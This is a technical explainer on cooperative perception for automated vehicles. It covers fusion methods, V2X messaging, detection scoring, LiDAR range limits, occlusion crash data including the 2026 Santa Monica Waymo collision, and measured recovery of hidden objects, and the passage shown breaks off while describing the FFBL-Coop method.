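# Occlusion and Long-Range Detection in Cooperative Perception: How Well Shared Sensing Works

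## What is cooperative perception, and how is its benefit scored?

Cooperative perception is the detection of objects using sensor data that vehicles, roadside sensors or drones share by radio. For example, a car may approach a junction where a parked van blocks its sensors' view of a pedestrian who is about to cross. A camera on a pole across the junction can see the pedestrian, and if it transmits the pedestrian's position in time, the car can brake before its own sensors detect the pedestrian.

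The van is an example of occlusion, in which another object, a building or the terrain blocks the line of sight. The other common reason to share data is range, because distant objects leave too little trace in a vehicle's sensor data to be detected reliably. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) identifies occlusion and limited range as the two limits that onboard sensors alone struggle to overcome.

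The car in this scene is the ego vehicle, which receives the help and whose detections are scored. Anything that shares data with it is a partner, whether another vehicle, a drone, or a roadside unit (fixed equipment that senses traffic, communicates with vehicles, or both). V2V means communication between vehicles, V2I between a vehicle and infrastructure, and V2X between a vehicle and anything else. Papers also use "collaborative" or "collective" perception, mostly to mean the same thing as cooperative perception.

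### From sensors to a list of objects

Each partner first works alone, measuring its pose (position and orientation) and scanning its surroundings with cameras or LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps as selection, transmission, alignment and fusion.

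Cooperative perception systems first select which data to share, because radio capacity is limited. Some request data only when the ego vehicle's own information is insufficient. Others send only the parts of the scene that probably contain objects. The data then travel over a short-range link. Huang and colleagues report that DSRC, the older Wi-Fi-based radio for vehicles, carries less than 10 megabits per second and has a range of less than a kilometre. US regulators have since favoured a cellular alternative, C-V2X.

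Alignment converts the partner's measurements into the ego vehicle's frame of reference. Suppose the camera is 60 m ahead of the car and 10 m to the left of its path, facing back towards it, and locates the pedestrian 35 m in front of itself and 13 m to its own left. The pedestrian is then 60 − 35 = 25 m ahead of the car and 13 − 10 = 3 m to its right. Alignment must also account for the measurement's age. In 0.2 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 0.3 m, and a car driving at 50 km/h moves almost 3 m. Both corrections depend on accurate poses, because an error in the camera's pose misplaces every object it detects.

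Fusion combines the aligned data with the car's own. The output is a list of objects, each usually represented by a box with a position, size, heading, class (such as "pedestrian") and confidence value.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Designs differ mainly in how much processing a partner does before it transmits. A modern detector has an encoder E, which turns raw sensor data X into features (arrays of numbers that a neural network has learned to extract), and a decoder D, which turns features into boxes. With N participants, the three kinds of fusion, in a slightly condensed version of Huang and colleagues' notation, are:

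- early fusion: D(E(fuse(X₁, …, X_N)))
- intermediate fusion: D(fuse(E(X₁), …, E(X_N)))
- late fusion: fuse(D(E(X₁)), …, D(E(X_N)))

In early fusion, the partners send raw data. The ego vehicle merges all the point clouds into one and runs a single detector on it. No detail is lost in transmission, but sending raw data takes a lot of bandwidth. *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a LiDAR that produces 1.3 million points per second. At 16 bytes per point (three coordinates and a brightness value, four bytes each), each partner would send about 21 megabytes, or 170 megabits, per second before compression. A DSRC link carries less than a sixteenth of that.

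In late fusion, each partner runs its own detector and sends only the resulting boxes. Each box is roughly 36 bytes: seven numbers for position, size and heading, plus a class and a confidence. Sending thirty boxes ten times a second takes under 0.1 megabits per second, around two thousand times less than sending the raw points. The ego vehicle then has to decide which boxes describe the same object. Xu and colleagues use non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident of several overlapping boxes.

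*V2X-BEVDet4D*, by Hawlader, Elghazaly and Frank, uses an even simpler method. It converts the roadside unit's objects into the car's coordinates, matches them to the car's own detections by distance and class, and adds the unmatched objects to the car's list. The pedestrian behind the van would be added at that last step. In the paper's detection test, the shared objects came from a dataset's correct labels, so the example is more useful for illustrating the procedure than for testing it. The weakness of late fusion is that partners send only their final detections, so the ego vehicle can't use the underlying evidence to correct their mistakes. If two partners each pick up a faint trace of a pedestrian and neither is confident enough to report it, the ego vehicle has nothing to combine.

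In intermediate fusion, partners share features. Each partner's network produces these as a map of the scene from above, with a column of numbers for every patch of ground, and the ego vehicle merges the maps before decoding them into boxes. In Xu and colleagues' method, the neighbours first project their points into the ego vehicle's frame, then extract features and compress them. The ego vehicle decompresses the maps and combines the features from different vehicles for the same spot using self-attention, a learned weighting that can give clear views more influence than noisy ones.

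Surveys generally place intermediate fusion between early and late fusion in bandwidth, but that holds only after the features are compressed or only some are selected for sending. Xu and colleagues score detections in an area 280 m long and 80 m wide. If a feature map of that area has patches 0.8 m across and 64 four-byte numbers per patch, values chosen here for illustration, it takes about 9 megabytes. One frame from a LiDAR running at ten frames per second takes about 2 megabytes. Compressing the map by a factor of 64 reduces it to 0.14 megabytes, or 11 megabits per second at the same frame rate, which is still slightly too much for DSRC.

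Research has nevertheless concentrated on intermediate fusion, which 71 of the 106 papers reviewed by Wan and colleagues used. Of the others, 15 used late fusion, 6 used early fusion and 6 mixed levels. The communication standards support only late fusion.

### The collective perception message

The standard format for sharing an object list is the collective perception message (CPM), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines in *Collective Perception Service* (2023). Every message gives the sender's reference position and a reference time. If the sender is a vehicle, the message also gives its orientation. For each object, the sender must include an identifier, a position and the time of measurement. Speed, acceleration, size, class and a quality score are optional. Each position or motion value comes with an estimate of its accuracy at the 95% confidence level,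 so the receiver can judge how far to trust it.

About once a second, by default, the sender also describes its sensors and the region each one covers. A receiver can draw lines from the sensor past each reported object to work out what ground that object hides. It can then distinguish road that the partner saw was empty from road that the partner could not see. If the van blocks the partner's view too, a list without a pedestrian is no evidence that the road behind the van is clear.

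Senders transmit messages every 100 milliseconds to one second, though for some uses a roadside unit may need to send one every 50 milliseconds. A message may leave out some detected objects. ETSI recommends default rules for vehicles to choose which objects to include, but roadside units may follow their own. Under the default rules, a newly detected object enters the next message if its quality score is high enough. After that, the sender repeats a car or motorcycle when it has moved more than 4 m, changed its speed by more than 0.5 m/s, turned by at least 4 degrees, or been absent from the messages for a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 m in about 0.3 seconds. Pedestrians and cyclists move too slowly for these movement thresholds to work well, so the sender should include all of them again as soon as any one has been absent for half a second.

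Each message must fit within the network's packet size, so the sender splits a long list of objects across several messages. When a sender that manages several radio channels runs short of capacity, it should leave out the objects least useful to others, such as those several neighbours have just reported. A companion document, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024), covers testing between different implementations.

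### Scoring the detections

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes that annotators or a simulator provide as correct. They usually judge whether a detection is close enough by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, or volume in three dimensions. Seen from above, a car might fill a box of 4 by 2 m. If the predicted box is 1 m too far forward, the overlap is 6 m², the total area is 10 m², and the IoU is 0.6. Xu and colleagues report scores at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, so this detection would count at the lower threshold and fail at the higher one. When it fails, it counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed car. Small objects leave less room for error. For a pedestrian in a box 0.6 m square, a shift of 20 cm lowers the IoU to 0.5.

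Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose there are ten objects around a car. On its own, the car finds six of them and raises one false alarm. With sharing, it finds eight and raises two false alarms.

| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 57 |
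| With sharing | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 75 |

Recall rises and precision falls, so it is unclear whether the car perceives better overall. Both numbers also depend on the minimum confidence at which the detector reports an object. Average precision (AP) combines them into one score that doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold. To compute it, evaluators rank the detections from most to least confident and record the precision so far each time a detection matches a new real object. They then average these values over all the real objects, counting zero for each one the detector never finds.

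Suppose the car alone makes seven detections and its one false alarm ranks fifth. The precisions at the six correct detections are then 1.00 four times, 0.83 and 0.86. Their sum divided by ten is 0.57, or 57 on a scale from 0 to 100. With sharing, suppose the two false alarms rank sixth and ninth of ten detections. The precisions are then 1.00 five times, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.80, which gives an AP of 75. Many benchmarks smooth the precision values first, which changes the result a little. AP rises here even though overall precision falls, because false alarms low in the ranking reduce AP only slightly. When there are several object classes, mAP is the mean of their AP scores.

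The cooperative gain is a vehicle's score with sharing minus its score alone, which is 18 points in the example. Some papers would instead divide that gain by the starting score and report a 32% improvement, so readers have to check which figure a paper uses. The marginal gain is the increase in score from adding one more partner.

Researchers must decide which objects to count among the ten. *DAIR-V2X* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) combined the objects labelled in the vehicle's data with those labelled in the roadside data, adding a roadside box wherever no vehicle box matched it in place and class. The vehicle alone therefore loses points for objects it had no way of detecting, which affects the size of the gain. Objects hidden from both viewpoints are not counted, so even a perfect score would not mean that the car knows about everyone near it. *DAIR-V2X* also measures the average number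 of bytes sent, to show when a method gains accuracy by using more bandwidth.

AP also gives no extra weight to hidden objects, such as the pedestrian behind the van. A gain of 18 points could come entirely from parked cars that the ego vehicle could already partly see. A more direct measure is recall on objects that a partner can see but the ego vehicle cannot. Wan and colleagues list such a metric but found that most studies use only scores designed for single vehicles.

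### The main datasets

Most published scores come from a small number of shared datasets:

- OPV2V is simulated, and its partners are other cars, with two to seven connected cars in each scene.
- V2X-Sim is simulated and combines two to five connected vehicles with roadside sensors.
- DAIR-V2X is real and pairs one car with roadside LiDAR and cameras at 28 intersections in Beijing.
- V2X-Seq is real and also pairs a car with roadside sensors in China, with support for tracking objects and predicting their motion.
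- V2V4Real is real and has two cars as each other's partners, on roads in the United States.
- V2X-Real is real and, as Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *V2X-Real*, describe it, brings together two cars and two roadside units.
- TUMTraf V2X is real and pairs one car with roadside sensors in Germany.
- Griffin is simulated and pairs a ground vehicle with a drone.

Cooperative perception is tested mostly on simulated data. Of the studies that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 67 used synthetic datasets and 39 used real ones, with some using both, and only three ran their own experiments on the road. Simulators normally supply exact positions and perfectly synchronised clocks, which real partners lack. DAIR-V2X remains a common choice of real dataset, and *ViCo3D* (2026) uses its roughly 9,000 synchronised vehicle and roadside frames.

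## Why can a vehicle's own sensors miss hidden and distant objects?

Besides occlusion and distance, a vehicle's sensors can miss an object because it lies outside their field of view, the directions they cover. Papers on cooperative perception often don't separate these causes. Huang and colleagues, for example, blame limited range "combined with obstructions" for unreliable detection of distant or occluded objects. The distinction between causes matters because better onboard sensors can fix some of these failures without data from a partner.

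Gaps in the field of view are the easiest to fix. A car with one forward camera can't detect a cyclist alongside it, but a second camera solves that. The vehicle's own body can also create a gap, as the pillar beside a windscreen does for a human driver. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this "static occlusion". They note that combining several onboard sensors can reduce it, but find that such systems are still vulnerable to "dynamic occlusion", in which other road users block the view. The labels are a little confusing, because a parked van causes dynamic occlusion even though it isn't moving. In their measurements, they count a road user as occluded only if it is within the vehicle's perceptual range and infrastructure or another vehicle blocks the view.

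Crashes involving human drivers provide some evidence of how a gap in the field of view affects safety. In *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, Hu and Cicchino (2026) examined turning crashes with pedestrians in seven US states and measured the blind zones of the vehicles involved. Compared with a small blind zone on the driver's side, a large one raised the odds of hitting a pedestrian in a left turn by 70% and a medium one by 59%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Large blind zones sharply increase pedestrian risk in left turns, study finds*. Cameras on the outside of an automated car have no windscreen pillar in front of them, so they should avoid most of this problem without any shared data.

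Better sensors also help with distance, up to a point. They do very little about a van.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. A pedestrian walks out from in front of the van at 1.5 m/s and first becomes visible 0.6 m from the side of the car's path. The pedestrian enters that path 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 s later, after the car has covered 5.6 m.

The car needs time to detect the pedestrian, choose a response and apply the brakes. Allow a delay τ of 0.5 s for all of this, and then hard braking at a = 7 m/s². At speed v, the stopping distance is

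d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 6.9 m + 13.8 m ≈ 21 m

A car that is at least 21 m from the crossing point when the pedestrian appears can stop in time. One that is 15 m away brakes for only the last 8 m and arrives at about 32 km/h. In the worst case, the car and the pedestrian reach the crossing point at the same moment. The car is 5.6 m away when the pedestrian appears, so it arrives before its brakes begin to act.

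Suppose a roadside camera detects the pedestrian earlier, and its warning reaches this car two seconds before the pedestrian enters the path. The car is then about 28 m from the crossing point and can stop with 7 m to spare. The car could still stop in time if the warning came only about 1.5 s ahead. At that moment, the pedestrian would still be 1.6 m short of where the car's own sensors could detect them.

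A higher-resolution LiDAR would not help, because its pulses can't pass through the van either. Moving the sensor sideways helps only slightly. If the sensor is 20 m behind the van's front corner and the pedestrian crosses 1 m beyond the front of the van, shifting the sensor by 1.8 m, the full width of the car, reveals another 1.8 × 1/20 = 0.09 m of the pedestrian's route. The pedestrian walks that far in 0.06 s. Raising the sensor helps more in traffic, since a LiDAR on the roof can see over an ordinary car, though not over a van. Radar can sometimes detect hidden objects because its waves bounce along the road under a vehicle and return from something beyond it, but these echoes are weak and hard to interpret.

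Faster processing is the more promising onboard improvement. Cutting the delay from 0.5 s to 0.2 s shortens the stopping distance by about 4 m, to 17 m. That would save some pedestrians, but the vehicle still could not stop in time for one who appears 5.6 m ahead.

### Why distant objects leave so few points

A LiDAR sends out its pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 0.35 m apart at 100 m. A car 1.8 m wide then returns about five columns of points, and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide returns one or two.

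The rows spread out in the same way as the columns. For an object of width w and height h at distance R, with beams separated by the angles Δθ horizontally and Δφ vertically (in radians), the number of points is roughly

N ≈ (w / RΔθ) × (h / RΔφ) = wh / (R²ΔθΔφ)

Distance appears once for the columns and once for the rows, so doubling it leaves a quarter of the points. With 0.2-degree spacing in both directions, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and the rear of a car 1.5 m high would return about this many points in one scan:

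| Distance | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 89 | 28 |
| 100 m | 22 | 7 |
| 150 m | 10 | 3 |
| 200 m | 6 | 2 |

These are best cases because they assume that every pulse returns. The returning light weakens with the square of distance, and dark clothing reflects little light, so some expected points go missing. Two or three points could come from a pedestrian, a signpost or noise.

Cameras also lose detail with distance. An image 3,840 pixels wide that spans 120 degrees has 32 pixels per degree, so a pedestrian at 100 m is about 9 pixels wide and 31 tall. At 200 m, the pedestrian covers a quarter as many pixels. That may still be enough to recognise a person, but a single camera estimates distance much less precisely than a LiDAR does.

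Partial occlusion removes points too. A pedestrian at 50 m who is three-quarters hidden returns about seven points, as many as a fully visible pedestrian at 100 m. Partial occlusion is common in traffic. *AutoCast* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 53% of the 204,000 labelled pedestrians and 59% of the 483,000 labelled vehicles in nuScenes, a dataset of real urban driving, are occluded. Most of these objects must be only partly hidden, because annotators label what the recording car's sensors picked up, so the dataset leaves out most pedestrians who were completely out of sight.

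The range a car needs depends on its speed. At 130 km/h, with the same delay and braking as before, it travels 18 m before the brakes act and another 93 m before it stops, for a total of 111 m. At that distance, a pedestrian returns about six points. A strip of torn tyre 0.6 m wide and 0.2 m high returns fewer than one on average, so a scan may miss it. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 181 m to stop, and a pedestrian at that distance returns two points.

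Current sensors have published ranges longer than these distances. Hesai, a Chinese LiDAR maker, rates its AT128 sensor for production cars at 200 m when the target reflects 10% of the light. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, gives a range of up to 500 m for the combined cameras, LiDARs and radars of its sixth-generation system. Neither figure measures how far away software can reliably recognise a pedestrian. The AT128's beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, so a pedestrian 200 m away returns only three or four points.

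However, onboard sensors can reduce the problem of distance. Halving the angle between beams both horizontally and vertically puts four times as many points on an object, so an object twice as far away gets the original number, if the pulses are strong enough. This requires four times as many measurements per scan, or limiting dense scanning to a narrower region. A vehicle with good sensors may therefore not need shared data to stop on a clear, straight motorway.

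Overtaking needs more range. A car that spends eight seconds overtaking at 90 km/h covers 200 m, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 200 m, so the driver, human or automated, has to know that about 400 m of road is clear. At that distance, a lidar with 0.2-degree spacing gets only one or two points from the front of a car, and a bend or the crest of a hill may hide the car completely.

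### How often a blocked view contributes to a crash

Official crash data suggest that blocked views contribute to a substantial minority of crashes. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) covers fatal and serious collisions with pedestrians from 2020 to 2024. Police recorded a view obscured by stationary or parked vehicles for 6% (about 760) of the 12,689 vehicles in collisions with at least one recorded factor. They recorded "ineffective observation" for 50%. The 6% excludes views blocked by moving traffic, buildings or bends. It also relies on the opinion of the reporting officer, who often assigns factors quickly and without an extensive investigation.

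Older American data show a higher share. In *Primary Pedestrian Crash Scenarios*, Jermakian and Zuby (2011) analysed federal records from 2005 to 2009 to help set priorities for pedestrian-detection systems. They focused on crashes in which the front of a single passenger vehicle struck a pedestrian, and on the three most common combinations of movement, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a car going straight. Something obscured the driver's view in 13% of these crashes and in 17% of the deaths, or roughly 400 deaths a year. Jermakian and Zuby acknowledge that a sensor's view may differ from the driver's because the sensor may be higher up or further forward.

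Three-quarters of the deaths in the same scenarios happened outside full daylight, so darkness was far more common than an obstruction. Onboard equipment can address darkness. LiDAR supplies its own light, and Jermakian and Zuby cite research showing that infrared systems let drivers detect pedestrians from farther away.

*Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) used a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose researchers gathered evidence at crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. The survey assigned each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure before the crash became unavoidable. In an estimated 757,000 intersection crashes, that reason was attributed to a driver. The critical reason was "turned with obstructed view" in 7.8% of these crashes and "inadequate surveillance", meaning that the driver failed to look properly,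 in 44.1%. The 7.8% excludes crashes where a blocked view contributed but was not the critical reason.

Sharing would prevent only some of the crashes counted in these percentages, because a partner would have to be in the right place and the driver or vehicle would have to act on its warning in time. However, the percentages are for human drivers, who also crash because they are distracted, drunk or speeding. As automated driving improves, a larger share of crashes could involve occlusion, even if the number of such crashes stays the same. Suppose that 13 of every 100 pedestrian crashes involve a blocked view, and that automation prevents four-fifths of the other 87 but none of the 13. Blocked views would then be involved in 13 of the roughly 30 remaining crashes, or about 43%.

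### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The report draws on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera.

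At about 8:30 a.m., five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but struck her near its front-right headlight; she had come from its left and had almost cleared its path. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

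The accounts differ on why the Suburban was there. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the crash, describes a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later description of a queue is probably more reliable because it is based on video. In both versions, a large vehicle hid the girl until she was close to the car's path.

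Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the sensors and software did nearly all they could from that point. Waymo also reports that its peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human driver in the same situation hitting her at about 14 mph. The difference in severity is meaningful, but the comparison is Waymo's own and covers only the reaction once the child had appeared. A careful human driver might have approached a line of cars outside a school more slowly.

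If the car had been in the same place at 15 mph when the girl appeared, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds, which is 289 − 36 = 253 for the car's drop from 17 to 6 mph but only 225 for a complete stop from 15 mph. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone.

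An earlier warning would also have helped. At the 7 m/s² used above, a car that has slowed to 6 mph needs another half a metre to stop. At its original speed, the car would have covered that distance in less than a tenth of a second, so braking a tenth of a second earlier could have prevented the collision. A connected roadside camera with a view into the gap between the queuing cars could have provided that warning. These calculations use Waymo's rounded speeds and assume constant braking, so they show how close the outcome was but can't reconstruct the crash.

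NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the likely presence of children. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

### Slowing down for someone who may be there

The main alternative to shared sensing is for a vehicle to identify the areas it can't see and drive accordingly, as careful human drivers do when they slow down beside parked cars. Wang and colleagues describe the usual automated version, in which the planner places "virtual obstacles" in the hidden areas. The planner identifies which parts of the road the car's sensors can't observe and assumes a pedestrian or vehicle is there. It then calculates everywhere that road user could be over the next few seconds, a method known as reachability analysis, and chooses a speed and path that would let the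 car avoid all of those positions.

The van example gives a simple version of the rule. If a hidden pedestrian would first become visible at a distance g from the car's path and moves at speed u, the car has g/u seconds before they enter it. It can either stop in time or reach the crossing point first, whatever its position when they appear, as long as

v ≤ 2a(g/u − τ)

With the same braking and delay as before, the highest safe speeds are:

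| Distance from path when first visible | Walking, 1.5 m/s | Running, 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | none | none |
| 1 m | 8 km/h | none |
| 1.5 m | 25 km/h | none |
| 2 m | 42 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 3 m | 76 km/h | 25 km/h |

"None" means that no speed is low enough, because the pedestrian could enter the car's path before the brakes act or just as they begin to. The other speeds only prevent the front of the car from hitting a pedestrian, who could still walk into its side.

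Moving away from the parked vehicles is very effective where there is room. Widening the gap from 0.6 m to 1.5 m makes 25 km/h safe for a walking pedestrian. On a narrow street with oncoming traffic, the car may have nowhere to move, and a planner that always allowed for a running child would have to drive very slowly. A 200 m street lined with parked cars takes 14 seconds at 50 km/h, 29 seconds at 25 km/h and 90 seconds at 8 km/h. Drivers behind may overtake dangerously, and passengers are unlikely to accept such slow travel on every residential street. At a junction, a car that waits until it is certain the way is clear may never go. Qiu and colleagues report that occlusion caused deadlocks as well as crashes in their simulations of vehicles that rely on their own sensors.

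Planners can avoid the worst delays by estimating how likely it is that a hidden area contains a road user. For example, a car needs more caution on a school street in the morning than on an empty industrial road at night. But the vehicle cannot see into the hidden area, so the estimate has to come from assumptions, which Wang and colleagues identify as the main weakness of such methods. The car will drive too fast past a van with a child behind it if the estimate is too low, and lose time at every van if it is too high.

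Even so, slowing down has a large practical advantage over sharing sensor data, because it needs no radio, no partner and no agreement between manufacturers. It also makes any remaining collision less severe. Jermakian and Zuby cite German crash data in which a pedestrian's risk of death was twice as high in impacts at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h. A fair test of cooperative perception should therefore compare it with a vehicle that drives cautiously around blind spots, which is much harder to beat than one that ignores them.

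The two approaches also work together. Wang and colleagues cite a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses V2X messages to update the probability that a virtual obstacle is real. If a roadside unit can see the area behind the van and reports it empty, the car can pass at normal speed. If no report arrives, or the unit's view is blocked too, the car slows down as it would alone.

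## How many hidden objects do other viewpoints recover?

Shared sensing can reveal an object hidden from the ego vehicle only if at least one partner can see it. The fraction of hidden objects that partners can see is therefore the upper limit on recovery, and detectors find only some of those objects.

Most published scores combine hidden and visible objects. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026), for example, reports that adding one roadside viewpoint raised car AP on DAIR-V2X from 68.5 to 75.6. Only a few studies score the hidden objects separately.

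### What a partner could see

Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TruckV2X*, measure the ceiling with the occlusion recovery rate:

occlusion recovery rate = (hidden objects that the partner can see) / (all objects hidden from the ego vehicle)

If 20 objects are hidden from a car and a nearby truck can see 16 of them, the rate is 0.8. This rate is an upper bound because the partner may not report everything it sees, and the ego vehicle may not use all of it correctly.

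Xie and colleagues calculated the rate in the CARLA driving simulator. Their 64 scenarios last 17 to 60 seconds and cover city streets, country roads, highways and several kinds of junction. Each has a car, an articulated truck and a roadside unit. The truck carries two LiDARs on its tractor and two on its trailer, and the roadside unit has one LiDAR, 4 m above the ground. Within 120 m, the truck typically hides 10 to 30 objects from the car and up to 20 from the roadside unit. It hides more when it turns, because the trailer swings at an angle to the tractor.

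The recovery rate depends heavily on which participant helps which. In some tests, the roadside unit or the truck takes the ego role.

| Whose hidden objects | Partner | Occlusion recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Truck | Above 0.8 in over 60% of cases |
| Car | Roadside unit | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Roadside unit | Truck | Above 0.8 even more often |
| Roadside unit | Car | Mostly below 0.4 |
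| Truck | Roadside unit | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Truck | Car | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |

The truck helps the car so much largely because the truck itself blocks the car's view, and its sensors are on the far side of that obstacle. By the same logic, a parked van would be the best partner for a car passing it, if the van had sensors and kept them on. In most cases with a high recovery rate, the truck was within 50 m of the car, and its help fell off quickly beyond that. A car adds much less to a roadside unit's view, probably because its sensors are lower and other traffic surrounds it.

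The best partner can also change within seconds. In one scene, the car enters a T-junction beside the truck, which blocks much of the car's view, and the truck's recovery rate is high. As the car approaches the exit, the truck blocks less of the view and its recovery rate falls, while the roadside unit's rate rises. A car that chose the truck as its only partner at the start would lose most of the benefit before leaving the junction.

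These rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because Xie and colleagues designed the scenarios around a large truck with four LiDARs, and most trucks on the road have none. The rates also count every object equally, so a parked car 100 m away matters as much as a child about to cross.

### The same question at a real roundabout

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoInfra*, made a similar measurement with real sensors. They drove an autonomous shuttle through a roundabout at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where eight roadside units are mounted about 7.5 m up on light poles. For each labelled road user, they counted the LiDAR points from the shuttle, from the roadside units, and from both together. They treated a pedestrian or cyclist as visible with at least 10 points and a vehicle with at least 30.

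They also calculated how often all relevant road users were visible at once. This test is stricter and closer to what a driver needs, since seeing four of five pedestrians isn't enough.

| Shuttle's position | Road users counted | Visible to shuttle | Visible with sharing | All visible at once, shuttle | All visible at once, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | Pedestrians and cyclists waiting to cross | 98.3% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
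| In the ring | Pedestrians and cyclists crossing | 80.5% | 99.7% | 75.8% | 99.6% |
| In the ring | Pedestrians and cyclists waiting to cross | 45.2% | 90.1% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| In the ring | Vehicles entering | 49.3% | 100.0% | 46.1% | 100.0% |
| Either | Pedestrians and cyclists within 30 m | 66.0% | 89.9% | 42.7% | 77.3% |
| Either | Vehicles within 30 m | 63.6% | 99.6% | 35.2% | 97.7% |

The shuttle needed almost no help as it entered the roundabout. Once inside, it had a usable view of fewer than half of the people waiting at the next crossing. Neither an average over the whole drive nor a test on a straight road would show this difference.

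Within 30 m, the roadside units recovered 98.9% of the vehicles that the shuttle missed, but only 57.1% of the pedestrians and cyclists. The table implies a recovery rate of about 70% for pedestrians and cyclists, because the share that the shuttle could not see fell from 34.0% to 10.1%. The two figures probably differ because some people returned fewer than ten points to the shuttle and fewer than ten to the roadside units, but at least ten in total. Late fusion would tend to miss these people, while early fusion might detect them.

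The study probably overstates how much the roadside units can detect, because the reference boxes came from the roadside data. A pedestrian whom every roadside unit missed would not appear in the count. All the shuttle runs were in clear weather, and few junctions have eight sensor units. Some of the shuttle's misses may also be due to a sparse LiDAR scan rather than an obstacle. Even with all eight units contributing, at least one pedestrian or cyclist within 30 m had fewer than ten points in 22.7% of frames.

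### How many hidden vehicles detectors find

A detector can miss an object even when it has enough points on it. *UMC* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by introducing a separate recall score for vehicles that a partner can see but the ego vehicle cannot. A perfect system would score 100%, since every vehicle in this group is visible to a partner.

The experiments used two simulated datasets, V2X-Sim and OPV2V, and a test area that reached only 32 m from the ego vehicle in each direction, so distance should explain few of the misses. All the methods in the table use intermediate fusion, except early fusion and the ego vehicle alone. UMC, the paper's own method, shares features at two levels of detail.

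| Method | Hidden vehicles found, V2X-Sim | AP, V2X-Sim | Hidden vehicles found, OPV2V | AP, OPV2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 4.6% | 51.9 | 12.3% | 54.7 |
| When2com | 4.8% | 52.1 | 15.9% | 55.1 |
| Where2comm | 45.0% | 62.1 | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| V2VNet | 44.7% | 58.5 | 24.7% | 59.0 |
| DiscoNet | 58.6% | 65.9 | 37.3% | 55.5 |
| Early fusion | 64.2% | 67.8 | 45.0% | 55.9 |
| UMC | 67.0% | 67.8 | 47.8% | 61.9 |

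The best method found about two-thirds of the hidden vehicles on V2X-Sim and just under half on OPV2V. When2com also receives data from partners but found almost none on V2X-Sim, which Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute to the crude way it combines features. So how a method combines features can matter as much as whether a partner has a good view.

The OPV2V results also show that AP can be a poor measure of how well a method recovers hidden objects. Early fusion found 45.0% of the hidden vehicles, against 12.3% for the ego vehicle alone, yet AP rose by only 1.2 points, partly because recall on the vehicles that the ego vehicle could already see fell from 69.3% to 64.6%. V2VNet had a higher AP than early fusion but found little more than half as many hidden vehicles.

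If a truck can see 80% of the objects hidden from a car, and the detector finds 67% of those, the car recovers about 54% of its hidden objects. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different simulations, but it shows that a car can still miss many hidden objects even when another vehicle can see most of them.

### FFBL-Coop and partly covered cars

*FFBL-COOP* (Wu and Bai, 2026) gives more recent results, grouped by how much of each car is hidden. Its system, FFBL-Coop, detects and tracks cars using only cameras. The partner, a roadside unit or a drone, sends a list of suspected objects. Each entry contains an estimated box and speed, a confidence value, an identity number and a one- or two-byte code that stands for a learned description of the object. An entry takes 53 or 54 bytes, and the total on V2X-Seq is about 8.5 kilobytes per second.

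The ego vehicle first corrects each entry for delay and converts it to its own coordinates. What happens next depends on the object's position:

- If the position falls inside one of the ego vehicle's camera images, the system uses the entry as a hint. Its network starts from the partner's estimate, examines that part of its own images again and refines the box.
- If the position falls outside all the images, the system adds the partner's box straight to its output.

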